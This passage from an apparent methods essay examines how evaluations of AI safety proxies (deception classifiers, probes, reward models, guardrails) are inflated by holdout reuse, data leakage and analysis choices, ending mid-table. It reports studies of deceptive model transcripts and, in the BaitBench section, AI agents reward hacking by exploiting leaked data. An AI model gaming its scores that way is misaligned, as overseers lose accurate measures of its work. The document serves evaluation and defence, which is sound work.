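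A safety holdout may resemble Gallego's benchmark more than its number of cases suggests. Many of the transcripts in *Telling FIBS* have the same kind of yes/no ending, and many of the tasks in *AgentDecept* are variants of one another. A language model used to improve a deception classifier could produce one that recognises a template instead of deception. A fresh sample built from the same templates wouldn't expose this, because the classifier would recognise them there too.

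### Private tests on a public leaderboard

A benchmark can mislead even if its test cases keep changing. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private models there in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Companies could publish only their best result.

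This is selection, and it needs no adaptive tuning. To measure it, the team, many of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, entered one of its models twice. One copy was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance, as LMArena argued in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. But a company that can choose to publish the higher of two ratings still benefits from chance differences.

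Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about how large the benefit is. Singh and colleagues' simulations don't settle it, since the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that the spread between the simulated models was arbitrary, and put the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The coin-flip arithmetic gives a figure in between. If 27 equally good models each had a margin of error of 21 points, the top scorer would on average score about 21 points too high, and more votes would reduce this excess.

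Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site's current policy, still lets companies test several unreleased versions, but a rating from before release stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. That works well for a site with constant visitors, but a developer with 200 deceptive transcripts has no similar supply of new data, so disclosing how many classifiers it tested matters more. If the developer tested 27 fixed classifiers on 400 transcripts and published the best, the correct margin of error is 9.3 points, but readers who know about only one of the tests would use 6.8.

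Singh and colleagues also trained models on different amounts of Arena data. Raising its share of the training data from zero to 70% increased the models' win rate against a rival model from 23.5% to 49.9% on 500 Arena-style questions, while their score on a general knowledge test fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replied that an AI judge, not human voters, had decided the wins. Even so, the result suggests that a developer can make a model much better at one benchmark's kind of question without improving it elsewhere.

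### Which protections apply to safety proxies

Holdout size makes the biggest difference. The table compares ImageNet's standard evaluation set, which has 50,000 cases, with the smallest validation sets in Bertran and colleagues' main experiments and with the 400 transcripts of the running example. The second row applies the counting bound to a recipe of 30 yes/no choices.

| | 50,000 cases | 5,000 cases | 400 cases |
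|---|---|---|---|
| 95% margin, one locked classifier | 0.6 points | 1.9 points | 6.8 points |
| 95% margin, recipe of 30 yes/no choices | 1.6 points | 4.9 points | 17.5 points |
| Luck of the best of 200 coin-flippers | 0.6 points | 1.9 points | 7 points |
| Gain from a vote of all 200 | 2 points | 6 points | 21 points |

A short recipe gives a useful guarantee against overfitting on ImageNet, but the same recipe gives almost none on a test set of 400 cases. Even a deliberate attack with 200 queries gains only 2 points on a test set of 50,000 cases, so the good record of large benchmarks is little evidence of what would happen with 400.

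Safety proxies also lack the protection against overfitting that comes from having many classes, since the label is usually just "deceptive" or "honest", and they often have several criteria. The protection from model similarity probably carries over, because two probes on neighbouring layers of the same model are likely to agree on most transcripts. Developers who tune a probe by hand may also try only a few dozen versions.

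Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of the deception classifier that agree on 360 of the 400 transcripts and guess on the other 40. Picking the version that scores best overstates its accuracy by about 1.5 points on average. This is much less than the 6.8-point margin for a single test, which suggests that developers can be fairly relaxed about light manual tuning.

The effect looks more serious if all 40 doubtful transcripts are deceptive. The best of the 20 versions then appears to miss about 24 of the 200 deceptive transcripts, although its true miss rate corresponds to 30. An automated search could produce a much larger error. If it tried 200 such versions and combined them by reversing and voting, it would get about 96% of the doubtful transcripts right and report only 12 misses. Similarity between versions limits the error in overall accuracy, but most of the missed deceptions can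 still go unreported.

The image benchmarks also held up best at ranking classifiers, which matters less for safety than measuring absolute error rates. Researchers mostly want to know which classifier is better, and they could still learn that from the old ImageNet. Someone who deploys a monitor needs to know how many deceptive replies it will miss and how many false alarms it will raise. Absolute error rates did change on the new images. The best CIFAR-10 classifier stayed in first place, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. If a monitor's false-positive rate likewise rose from 1% to 3%, its human reviewers would have three times as many false alarms to check. Harder images probably caused most of the change on CIFAR-10, so limiting queries would not have prevented it. Roelofs and colleagues likewise suspect that distribution shift is a more pressing problem than reuse.

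Most of this is inference from other kinds of classifier. The only safety proxy in these studies is Bertran and colleagues' reward model, which they trained on 160,000 of Anthropic's public comparisons between responses and validated on 5,000 more. It showed no overfitting when the agents saw only scores, and the reproducers matched it at all four checkpoints. But it was a small model built on GPT-2, and its score was an average over ordinary comparisons, so the result is little evidence about a detector of rare deception with a few hundred test cases. Bertran and colleagues also didn't train a language model against the reward model, so the result doesn't cover Goodhart effects.

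For probes, the closest evidence is Kramár and colleagues' experiment with 100 random starting points, which showed that selection effects occur with safety proxies. But they didn't use holdout results to guide later designs, so the experiment doesn't measure adaptive overfitting.

A study like the one on Kaggle would measure overfitting directly. Developers could tune deception classifiers on a public half of the labelled transcripts, then compare the scores with those on a private half. A single developer with 400 transcripts would learn little, because at 90% accuracy the scores on the two halves can differ by nearly 6 points by chance. Pooling results from many separate holdouts, as Roelofs and colleagues did, would make smaller effects detectable.

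## Leakage between the proxy's training data and its validation data

All the defences against holdout reuse depend on keeping the holdout out of the proxy's training. Leakage occurs when information about the validation cases reaches the proxy through its training data, features or labels. It can invalidate a score even the first time the holdout is used.

Suppose the deception classifier gets 80% of new transcripts right, but half of the 400 holdout transcripts have near-copies in its training data. It gets all 200 of those right and 160 of the others, so it scores 90% on its first and only test. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply, because this classifier isn't independent of the test cases, and the interval it would give for the true accuracy, 83% to 97%, excludes 80%. A larger holdout with the same share of copies would narrow the interval, but it would still be centered near 90%.

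Noise doesn't help, because the leak happened before the first query, so the noisy answers scatter around 90% instead of 80%. Thresholdout can make things worse, because leakage narrows the gap between the training and holdout scores, which makes an inflated training score more likely to pass. Preregistration doesn't help either, since a developer who committed to the analysis in advance would calculate the same 90%.

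### Eight kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers that documented errors in 294 studies across 17 fields. Leakage occurred in every field. In research on predicting civil wars, for example, complex models seemed to beat logistic regression by a wide margin, but the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage. They distinguish eight kinds of leakage, and the table adds examples from safety.

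| Kind | What goes wrong | Example with a safety proxy |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | The developer scores the proxy on its training data | Reporting a probe's accuracy on the transcripts that set its weights |
| Joint preprocessing | The developer processes all the data before splitting them | Duplicating the rare deceptive transcripts to balance the classes, then splitting, so that copies land on both sides |
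| Joint feature selection | The developer picks features using all the data | Choosing which layer to probe from results that include the holdout |
| Duplicates | The same case is on both sides | Training and testing on two public collections that share a popular jailbreak prompt |
| Illegitimate features | An input gives away the label but won't be available in use | Letting the classifier read the instruction that told the model to lie |
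| Temporal leakage | Test cases are older than training cases | Testing a jailbreak detector on attacks from 2023 after training it on later attacks that imitate them |
| Non-independence | Training and test cases have a common origin | Putting excerpts from one conversation on both sides |
| Sampling bias | The test cases don't represent the population of interest | Dropping the transcripts that labellers disagreed about |

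Sampling bias is better treated as distribution shift, because it can occur even when the proxy has learned nothing about the validation cases. The other seven give the proxy, or the person building it, information that neither should have.

Kapoor and Narayanan also explain that leakage is less of a problem in competitions because an impartial organiser holds the test data, whereas a scientist usually has access to the whole dataset while building the model. Most developers of safety proxies have the same access as the scientist.

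### Common origins and telltale styles

Developers can easily make the holdout depend on the training data by accident, because the standard method is to split the rows at random. If a developer cuts 100 long conversations into 2,000 excerpts and puts a random fifth of them in the holdout, nearly every conversation will have excerpts in both the training set and the holdout. The classifier can then learn to recognise individual conversations rather than deception.

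Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BaitBench*, planted this kind of leakage on purpose. In one of their tasks, an AI agent had to predict a number y for each row of a table, and the rows came in groups from the same source, such as one user or device. They generated the numbers as

y = β·x + b + noise

where x is the row's features, β·x is the part that anyone can learn from them, and b is a random quirk that all rows from one source share. A model can't work out b from the features. But it can look b up for a source that was in the training data, which improves its score on the public test and is useless for new sources.

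AI judges classed 82.5% of runs on this task as reward hacking, meaning the agent raised its score in a way that didn't carry over to new data. On a similar task with near-duplicate rows and no source labels, the figure was 72.5%. A prompt that warned against leakage, duplicates and overlapping sources lowered the average rate across all tasks by only 6 points, to 54%. A developer who lets an agent tune a safety proxy should remove the overlap first, because warning the agent about it mostly doesn't work.

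Staged data can also reveal the label through style. Suppose the developer gets deceptive replies by instructing a model to lie, and honest ones by asking it the same questions normally. The instructed lies may be shorter or more emphatic. A classifier that learns this difference will do well on a holdout staged the same way, but a model that lies without being told to may write differently. Removing the instruction from the transcript fixes the illegitimate feature in the table but doesn't remove the difference in style.

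### Validation cases in the base model

Most text classifiers and reward models start from a language model already trained on a large part of the web. If that training text included the validation cases, the developer can't remove the leak by splitting the data into training and validation sets. Suppose the language model has memorised a public set of labelled transcripts, and the developer trains a classifier on half of them. The classifier may learn to rely on the memorised labels, which works just as well on the other half.

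Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found direct evidence of such memories. They gave four base models (models that have not been trained as assistants) a few solved examples and one test question, and let them keep writing after the answer. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the right answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz, and 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with their reference solutions. In one case it copied the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

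Qin and colleagues then recalculated the scores on 20 benchmarks, counting every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last of the four models. This adjustment is too harsh on questions the model might have solved anyway. It is also too lenient, because it only counts questions reproduced exactly, and a model can train on a question without reproducing it. None of the 20 benchmarks tests a safety proxy, but a public set of deceptive transcripts could be scraped into training data just as easily.

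Checking for contamination after training is unreliable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained models on benchmark questions and then tried ten detection methods. The best method at first had an average AUROC of 89%, but a short round of reinforcement learning made the contamination harder to detect. When they instead contaminated an advanced reasoning model as the last step of its training, nearly all the methods did little better than guessing.

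### One judge for both sides

Many developers have an AI judge label their data. If the same judge labels the training and validation data, the proxy is scored as correct when it copies the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge labels 90% of transcripts correctly, and a classifier agrees with it on 95%, including all the ones the judge got wrong. The classifier appears to be 95% accurate, but it is wrong on the 10% the judge mislabeled and on the 5% where it disagrees with a correct label. Its true accuracy is 85%, and more labels from the same judge won't reveal the difference.

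Real judges do make systematic mistakes of this kind. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on about 82,000 pairs of responses. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, had labelled 73% of the pairs. They noticed that ArmoRM often rated a small language model's answers above those of much larger ones. Suspecting a bias, they subtracted a small amount from the small model's scores before selecting data, without working out the right correction. If ArmoRM had also labelled the final test, RewardBench, a reward model with the same bias would have scored well. RewardBench's labels come from other sources, but it turned out to have a different leak.

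### Skywork and RewardBench

RewardBench is a public benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model gets a prompt right if it gives the better response a higher score. In October 2024, Skywork AI's two reward models ranked first and seventh on the RewardBench leaderboard. The larger model averaged 93.8% and the smaller 92.5%.

While Liu and colleagues at Skywork were writing their paper, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 prompts in Skywork's training data might overlap with the benchmark. Any overlap was unintentional. The prompts came from a synthetic dataset in which Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, had generated both the users' questions and the answers. The RewardBench team suspected that Llama had been trained on the benchmark's prompts and was reproducing them. If so, the prompts leaked into Skywork's data through a model that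 Skywork had not trained.

The RewardBench team supplied a script that detects long runs of shared words. It found matches for 673 of the benchmark's prompts in Skywork's data. Two other popular training sets also overlapped with the benchmark, and the larger, with about 700,000 pairs, matched 800 prompts. Skywork removed the overlapping pairs from the synthetic dataset and retrained both models.

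| Model | RewardBench, original data | RewardBench, cleaned data | RewardBench 2, original data | RewardBench 2, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B | 92.5% | 93.1% | 73.1% | 71.8% |
| Skywork 27B | 93.8% | 94.3% | 75.8% | 75.3% |

RewardBench scores rose after the overlapping pairs were removed, although removing a leak should lower them. Liu and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt that the overlap had helped, and suggested that the removed pairs might have reflected different preferences from the benchmark's. Another likely reason scores didn't fall is that only the prompts overlapped. A reward model learns which of two responses is better, so it gains little from having seen a prompt with different responses. The cleaning left 460 benchmark prompts with a match in the training data, but removing those pairs too made almost no difference.

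The gains are small enough to be luck, and they didn't carry over to RewardBench 2, a later benchmark with mostly new prompts, where both cleaned models scored slightly lower than the originals. The case shows how easily a leak can happen, but provides no evidence that this one inflated the scores. An overlap count doesn't measure how wrong a score is. To find that out, somebody has to retrain the proxy without the overlapping data, as Skywork did, and preferably test both versions on new cases.

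RewardBench had already lost some of its value as a holdout for another reason. Liu and colleagues had used it to compare eight loss functions (formulas for what the training should minimise). The standard one scored highest, at 93.8%, ahead of two others at 93.7% and 93.6%. Picking the winner on the benchmark and then reporting its score there risks adaptive overfitting, even if no prompts overlap.

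After releasing the models, the team filtered the data further and reached 96.8% on RewardBench with the larger model and 95.5% with the smaller. They withheld these versions for more testing and wrote that it was unclear whether the scores reflected overfitting or better reward models. They couldn't have determined this from RewardBench alone, because leakage, selection and real improvement all affect the score.

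### Reward-model benchmarks since then

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) raised similar doubts. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results when developers used them to train a language model. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the Skywork team compared 31 leading open reward models and found that those scoring over 90% on RewardBench did not consistently outperform those scoring about 80% when tested on seven newer benchmarks. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so a leak in one popular dataset could have affected much of the leaderboard.

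*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the first RewardBench and was designed to limit leakage. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions that users had typed into a chatbot. The team checked the prompts against twenty common tests of language models and found no overlap. Each prompt has four responses instead of two, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. Existing reward models score about 20 points lower than on the first version. Most of that drop probably comes from harder questions and the extra responses, so it doesn't measure how inflated the old scores were.

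Reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves provide a better clue. Those models' scores on the two benchmarks agreed more closely than other people's models' scores did, which suggests that outside developers may have tuned their models to the first version.

The new benchmark also has a weakness in the part that tests whether responses stay on topic. The good response is always a model's normal answer, and the three bad ones always come from an altered prompt. A reward model could therefore get everything right by recognising answers to altered prompts. The best models score up to 98% on this part, compared with at most 66% on following precise instructions. This part may be easier, but the high scores could also reflect a difference in style between the good and bad responses.

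Once a new benchmark is public, researchers can also use it to develop the proxies it was meant to test. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), researchers used 500 RewardBench 2 cases to improve the instructions for an AI judge, then tested the judge on 1,263 others. The two sets share no cases, but they were built the same way, so any stylistic cue to the right answer appears in both.

### A 57-point drop

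In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrails, a type of safety proxy that companies already use. Guardrails are classifiers that screen requests to a language model and block harmful ones. Young used 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest score on the public prompts, 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones, the largest drop in the study.

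Young considers it possible that Qwen3Guard had memorised the public prompts, but says that the study can't prove it. The mix of prompts explains some of the drops in accuracy. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B lets most prompts through, so it is right about 97% of harmless prompts but only 22% of harmful ones, and its accuracy falls when a set has fewer harmless prompts. The table corrects for this by reweighting the public results to the new mix, assuming that each guardrail is equally accurate on harmless prompts from either set.

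| Guardrail | Public prompts | Public prompts, reweighted | New prompts | Remaining drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 51% | 49.7% | 2 points |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 27% | 24.8% | 3 points |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 38% | 29.7% | 8 points |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 85% | 41.5% | 43 points |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 91% | 33.8% | 57 points |

The mix explains nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's drop in accuracy and none of Qwen3Guard's. It also undermines Young's recommendation to judge guardrails mainly by how little their accuracy drops. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B does best by that standard, but it is right about half the time on both sets, and random guessing would show no drop at all.

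The new prompts also differed in kind from the public ones. A typical public prompt asks for a script that hijacks a computer to mine cryptocurrency. In one new prompt, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get into the company's vendor database. Young acknowledges that the new prompts may be biased towards styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed. This makes the new set useful for finding weaknesses, but a poor basis for estimating how often a guardrail fails in ordinary use.

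The labels may differ too. Another of Young's examples of a hard-to-detect prompt is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", which many people would consider a legitimate question. If a guardrail lets it through, its developers may have used a different rule from the study's for what to block. The study's annotators agreed closely with each other, but that doesn't show that Alibaba would have applied the same rule.

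### Finding the causes of a drop

A developer who sees such a drop can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. In an invented example, the deception classifier scores 90% on its old holdout and 62% on transcripts from a new product. The developer keeps the classifier fixed and scores it on five sets of cases.

| Cases | Accuracy | Fall from the row above | Cause of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
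| Old holdout with its original labels | 90% | | |
| Old holdout, relabelled by the rule for the new cases | 87% | 3 points | Label differences |
| The same, without cases that overlap the training data | 81% | 6 points | Leakage |
| Fresh sample, collected by the old procedure | 79% | 2 points | Adaptive overfitting |
| Transcripts from the new product | 62% | 17 points | Distribution shift |

In this example, a developer who blamed leakage for the whole 28 points would clean the training data and recover very little. The classifier mostly needs training examples from the new product.

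The cases that don't overlap with the training data may be harder than the ones that do. To check, the developer can score a second classifier whose training data overlap with neither group. If it also does worse on the cases without overlap, some of the 6 points reflect difficulty. The fresh sample needs the same overlap check as the holdout, because the classifier will also recognise any templates it shares with the training data. That part of the leakage then shows up only with the new product, where it looks like distribution shift.

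Sampling error is a bigger obstacle. At around 80% accuracy, two independent samples of 400 can differ by more than 5 points by chance, so the 2-point difference in the example is no evidence of adaptive overfitting. Relabelling is easier to measure because it compares two sets of labels for the same transcripts.

For Qwen3Guard, the first step would be to have one group of people label the public and new prompts together by a single rule, without knowing which were which. Outsiders can't remove the overlapping prompts unless Alibaba discloses the training data, but they could collect new jailbreaks from the same sources as the public ones, using only prompts that people wrote after the guardrail's release. A lower score on those would suggest leakage or adaptive overfitting but couldn't separate the two, and it could also reflect changes in attack style over time. If the score stayed near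 91%, most of the 57-point gap would come from the new prompts' style and labels.

Another option is to reword the public prompts without changing what they ask for. If the score falls sharply, the guardrail depends on the wording. Lambert warns that such a drop doesn't prove contamination, because a model trained for one format can fail the same way.

### Keeping the two sides apart

The most dependable remedy is to split the data by group. The developer decides which transcripts share an origin, such as a conversation, template or source, and puts each group entirely in either the training data or the holdout. This usually lowers the score and makes the holdout effectively smaller than its transcript count. If the 400 transcripts come from 40 templates with ten transcripts each, only the 40 template averages are independent, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 21.5 points instead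 of 6.8. If transcripts from one template vary a lot, the true uncertainty is smaller, but Hoeffding's margin doesn't reflect that.

How strict the split should be depends on what the classifier is claimed to do. It is fair to have the same 40 templates in both the training and validation data only if the classifier will never have to monitor conversations built on other templates. Kapoor and Narayanan make the same exception, and point out that the groups of related examples are often unknown. Skywork, for example, couldn't have grouped its synthetic prompts with the RewardBench prompts they may have come from, because the data didn't record the connection.

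Splitting by time means testing only on cases that are newer than all the training data, including the base model's. This is the simplest protection against leaks through pretraining. It fails when new cases repeat old ones, as when people repost a jailbreak from 2023 or a language model generates "new" prompts that reproduce its training data. The newer cases may also differ in other ways, so a lower score isn't necessarily due to removing leakage.

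Text matching catches copies that the split missed. Lambert describes the usual methods, which look for a run of shared words, often eight, or a shared string of perhaps 50 characters. Such a search found that WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, overlapped with safety evaluations. But text matching can miss a copy that has been only slightly reworded. "The agent told the user that it had sent the printable label" and "The assistant claimed to have emailed a label ready for printing" describe the same lie without sharing three words in a row. The method also produces false alarms when many transcripts contain the same standard instructions.

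Semantic matching turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and flags pairs whose numbers are close. It can catch rewordings and translations, but the developer has to choose a similarity threshold. A low threshold removes every transcript about a return label, including honest ones that the classifier needs to learn the difference, while a high threshold misses distant paraphrases. Neither method detects a common judge or a telltale style, because transcripts about different subjects can share these.

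To check for telltale styles, the developer can train a simple classifier on the suspected cue alone, such as reply length. If length predicts the label well in staged data, the developer can pair honest and deceptive replies of similar length and test the real classifier on those. This only works for cues that someone has thought of.

To avoid using the same AI judge for the training and validation data, researchers can have people, or at least a different AI judge, label the validation data without seeing the proxy's scores. Two AI judges may still make the same mistakes, especially if they were trained on similar data. For RewardBench 2's factual accuracy test, Malik and colleagues used two language models and kept a response only when both gave it the same label. This removes many errors, but it probably also removes the hardest cases, which makes the test too easy.

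Human labels can leak as well. For their second series of reward models, Liu and colleagues had people label a set of response pairs and used it to choose the best version of the model. They also searched for pairs similar to the ones the model got wrong, to add to the training data, and showed AI judges the human-labelled examples as a guide to labelling the new pairs. Even if none of the human-labelled pairs had been used for training, they would have shaped the selection and labels of the training data. The team kept a separate human-labelled set for sanity checks and based its published comparisons on outside benchmarks. A developer with only 400 labelled transcripts can't easily get a second set, and has to choose between using them to improve the classifier and using them to test it.

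## Forking paths in the analysis of a safety proxy

A developer can split the data cleanly, test a locked classifier once and still report a misleading result, because somebody has to decide how to score the test. In the first worked example, the developer read the classifier's errors and then dropped twelve transcripts as ambiguous. The classifier had got ten of them wrong, so accuracy rose from 90% to 92.3%. Even if all twelve were ambiguous, the developer found them by reading the errors, and would have dropped different transcripts if the classifier had made different errors.

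Researchers have to decide which cases to exclude, which measures to combine and when to stop collecting data, and often several answers are defensible. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) calls these choices "researcher degrees of freedom".

### One analysis can still be one of many

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that such choices create a multiple-comparisons problem even for a researcher who runs a single analysis and states the hypothesis in advance. The argument goes like this:

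1. A test at the 5% level promises that, if there is no real effect, the researcher's procedure will find one in only 5% of repeated samples.
2. That procedure includes every decision about which cases to keep, how to code them and what to compare.
3. One scientific hypothesis usually fits several different statistical results.
4. A researcher who hasn't fixed these decisions in advance makes some of them after seeing the data, and would have made others if the data had looked different.
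5. The true error rate therefore depends on all the analyses the researcher would have run on other data, and it can be well above 5%.

In Gelman and Loken's notation, T(y; φ) is a test on data y with choices φ fixed in advance. When the choices depend on the data, the test becomes T(y; φ(y)), and the usual p-value no longer applies.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether two probes differ, and has equal numbers of chat and agent transcripts. A difference on chat alone, on agents alone or overall would be worth reporting, and so would a gap that changes between chat and agents. If the probes are equally good, each of these four comparisons has a 5% chance of reaching significance, but the chance that at least one does is about 13%. A developer who looks at the results and tests only the most striking comparison has that same 13% false-alarm rate, despite running only one test.

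Gelman and Loken's examples come from psychology. In 2013, two teams published studies of the menstrual cycle in the same journal. One defined peak fertility as days 6–14 of the cycle and reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. The other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and reported that fertility pushed single and married women's votes in opposite directions. Both rules are defensible, and neither team had registered its rule. If the first team had seen a lot of red clothing in the first few days of the cycle, it could have adopted the second team's rule, which excludes those days, and cited the literature for it.

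Gelman and Loken argue that researchers who rely on a p-value can fairly be criticised for what they would have done with different data, because a p-value is itself a statement about data that nobody saw. Some researchers insist that they would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like. Gelman and Loken find this implausible and ask why those researchers didn't preregister. They have more sympathy for the reply that a paper should report what its authors found, but then the p-value can't serve as evidence that the finding isn't noise.

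They don't conclude that the findings are false. Multiplicity does little harm when effects and samples are large and measurements are precise. Safety holdouts with a few dozen or a few hundred deceptive transcripts rarely meet those conditions.

### Related problems

P-hacking means running many analyses and reporting the best. Gelman and Loken regret that the term has spread so widely, because researchers who know they ran only one analysis conclude that the problem doesn't apply to them. With forking paths, each decision looks like the only sensible one given the data, so the researcher may never notice making a choice.

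Unlike adaptive overfitting, where the developer changes the proxy, forking paths can arise when the developer changes only how they judge it. A developer could use a log to rule out adaptive overfitting on a holdout by showing that they scored one locked classifier once, but they could still have picked the exclusion rule after reading the errors.

Leakage occurs when information about the validation cases gets into the proxy. Forking paths are a different problem, because there the analyst has information about the results when choosing the analysis. Repeating exactly the same analysis on a fresh sample removes any advantage from choices that happened to suit the first sample, but it may not remove a leak.

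### How much the liberties add up

Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments with two groups of 20 observations each and no treatment effect. The simulated researcher took one or more common liberties and claimed a finding if any of the resulting tests was significant. The table gives the share of 15,000 simulated samples that produced a false finding.

| Liberty | 5% level | 1% level |
|---|---|---|
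| A: use either of two related measures, or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| B: add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| C: control for gender, or test whether the effect depends on it | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| D: run three conditions, then drop one or keep all three | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| A and B | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| A, B, C and D | 60.7% | 21.5% |

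When there is no real effect, a researcher who takes all four liberties is more likely than not to get a false finding. With repeated peeking alone, a researcher who starts with 10 observations per group, tests again after each new one, and stops when the result is significant or each group reaches 50 gets a false finding 22% of the time.

To show that the problem isn't confined to simulations, Simmons and colleagues ran an experiment with 20 students. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, they reached the impossible conclusion that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger.

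These rates are upper limits for forking paths, because the simulated researcher tries every analysis and so finds any significant result. A researcher who follows one path through the data will sometimes miss the analysis that is significant by chance.

More data doesn't lower these rates. Wegener, Pek and Fabrigar (2024), in *Accumulating evidence across studies*, repeated the simulations with ten times as many observations, and the rate for all four liberties went from 60.8% to 60.1%. When they required a second study to give a significant result in the same direction with the same measures, covariates and conditions, the rate fell to 5.7%. That figure assumes the researcher ran only two studies. If the researcher runs four and can hide the failures, the chance of a matching pair is at least 20%.

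For a safety proxy, the size of the error matters as well as its frequency. A larger holdout helps limit the size, because differences due to chance shrink as the sample grows, but it doesn't shrink differences that come from changing what is measured. If a classifier catches fewer misleading omissions than outright lies, its score will depend on whether omissions count, however many transcripts the developer collects.

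### The forks in a validation

The table lists the main decisions in roughly the order in which a developer meets them.

| Decision | Some defensible options |
|---|---|
| What counts as a violation | False statements only, or misleading omissions too |
| Who or what labels it | One expert, a majority of three people, or an AI judge with a particular prompt |
| Which cases to exclude | Disputed labels, role-play, repeated runs of one task |
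| Refusals and unreadable outputs | Retry, leave out, count as a miss, or count as a flag |
| Probe layer and pooling | A middle or late layer; the average over a reply or its highest-scoring word |
| Threshold | A false-positive rate of 1% or 2%, on ordinary traffic or on test cases |
| Headline metric | AUROC, accuracy, or sensitivity at a fixed threshold |
| Subgroups to report | All cases together, each kind of deception, or the worst kind |
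| When to stop collecting | At a fixed number, when the money runs out, or after a pass |

The result can depend heavily on how a violation is defined. In *AgentDecept*, the probe for false claims caught 56.8% of deceptive runs at a 2% false-positive rate. When Zhang and colleagues also counted concealment and equivocation, their combined detector caught 35.9%. Both figures are legitimate, but a summary that didn't define deception could cite either one.

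Labelling is just as sensitive. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang (2026) wrote twelve prompts for one AI judge, all with the same definition of harm, and had it label six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. The judge labelled 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful under one prompt and 37.5% under another, a difference of about 97 of 400 labels. Most of the difference came from wording that should not matter, such as calling the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator".

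The effect varied widely across models and kinds of request. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points, and the safest and least safe models kept their ranks under every prompt. Rates shifted by up to 39.6 points for copyright requests but not at all for harassment. The study has no human labels to show which prompt is right. Leaving out the 4.6% of verdicts that the software couldn't read was another fork, but the main conclusions held under other ways of handling them.

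The choice of layer may matter less than the attention it gets suggests. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on activations from a model given paired instructions to be honest or deceptive. The wording of those instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 0.6% for the choice of which words to pool. However, they tried only three layers, so the layer might explain more of the variation in a wider search.

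Developers can choose a layer without using the holdout. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares all 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data and picks the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. Other teams select by accuracy or with a different kind of probe. Any of these rules is safe if the developer chooses it in advance. If the developer compares layers on the holdout instead, the proxy itself changes and the problem becomes adaptive overfitting.

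Natarajan and colleagues also measured how much choosing a probe after seeing the results can raise the score. Their default probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 on ten datasets. The best single probe, which they picked on separate validation cases, reached 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset after seeing the scores gave 0.797, more than tripling the apparent gain over the default. They label that figure as a ceiling. Some of the gain is probably real, since probes aimed at a known kind of deception often beat the default in their tests on synthetic data. If a report gave only the 0.797, readers couldn't tell how much of the gain was real and how much was luck.

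Choosing among exclusion rules has a similar effect. In simulated reaction-time experiments, *The hazards of dealing with response time outliers* found that the false-alarm rate doubles when researchers can choose among three ways of handling extreme values, and triples when they can choose among six.

### Forty-eight ways to score one classifier

Suppose a company will deploy the deception classifier if it catches at least 90% of deceptive transcripts and flags no more than 8% of honest ones. The classifier catches 170 of the 200 deceptive transcripts in the holdout, or 85%. These 200 fall into five groups.

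| Deceptive transcripts | Total | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that are true but misleading | 20 | 12 |
| Labellers disagreed | 12 | 6 |
| Classifier gave no readable score | 8 | 0 |
| Repeated runs of the same tasks | 20 | 20 |
| All others | 140 | 132 |

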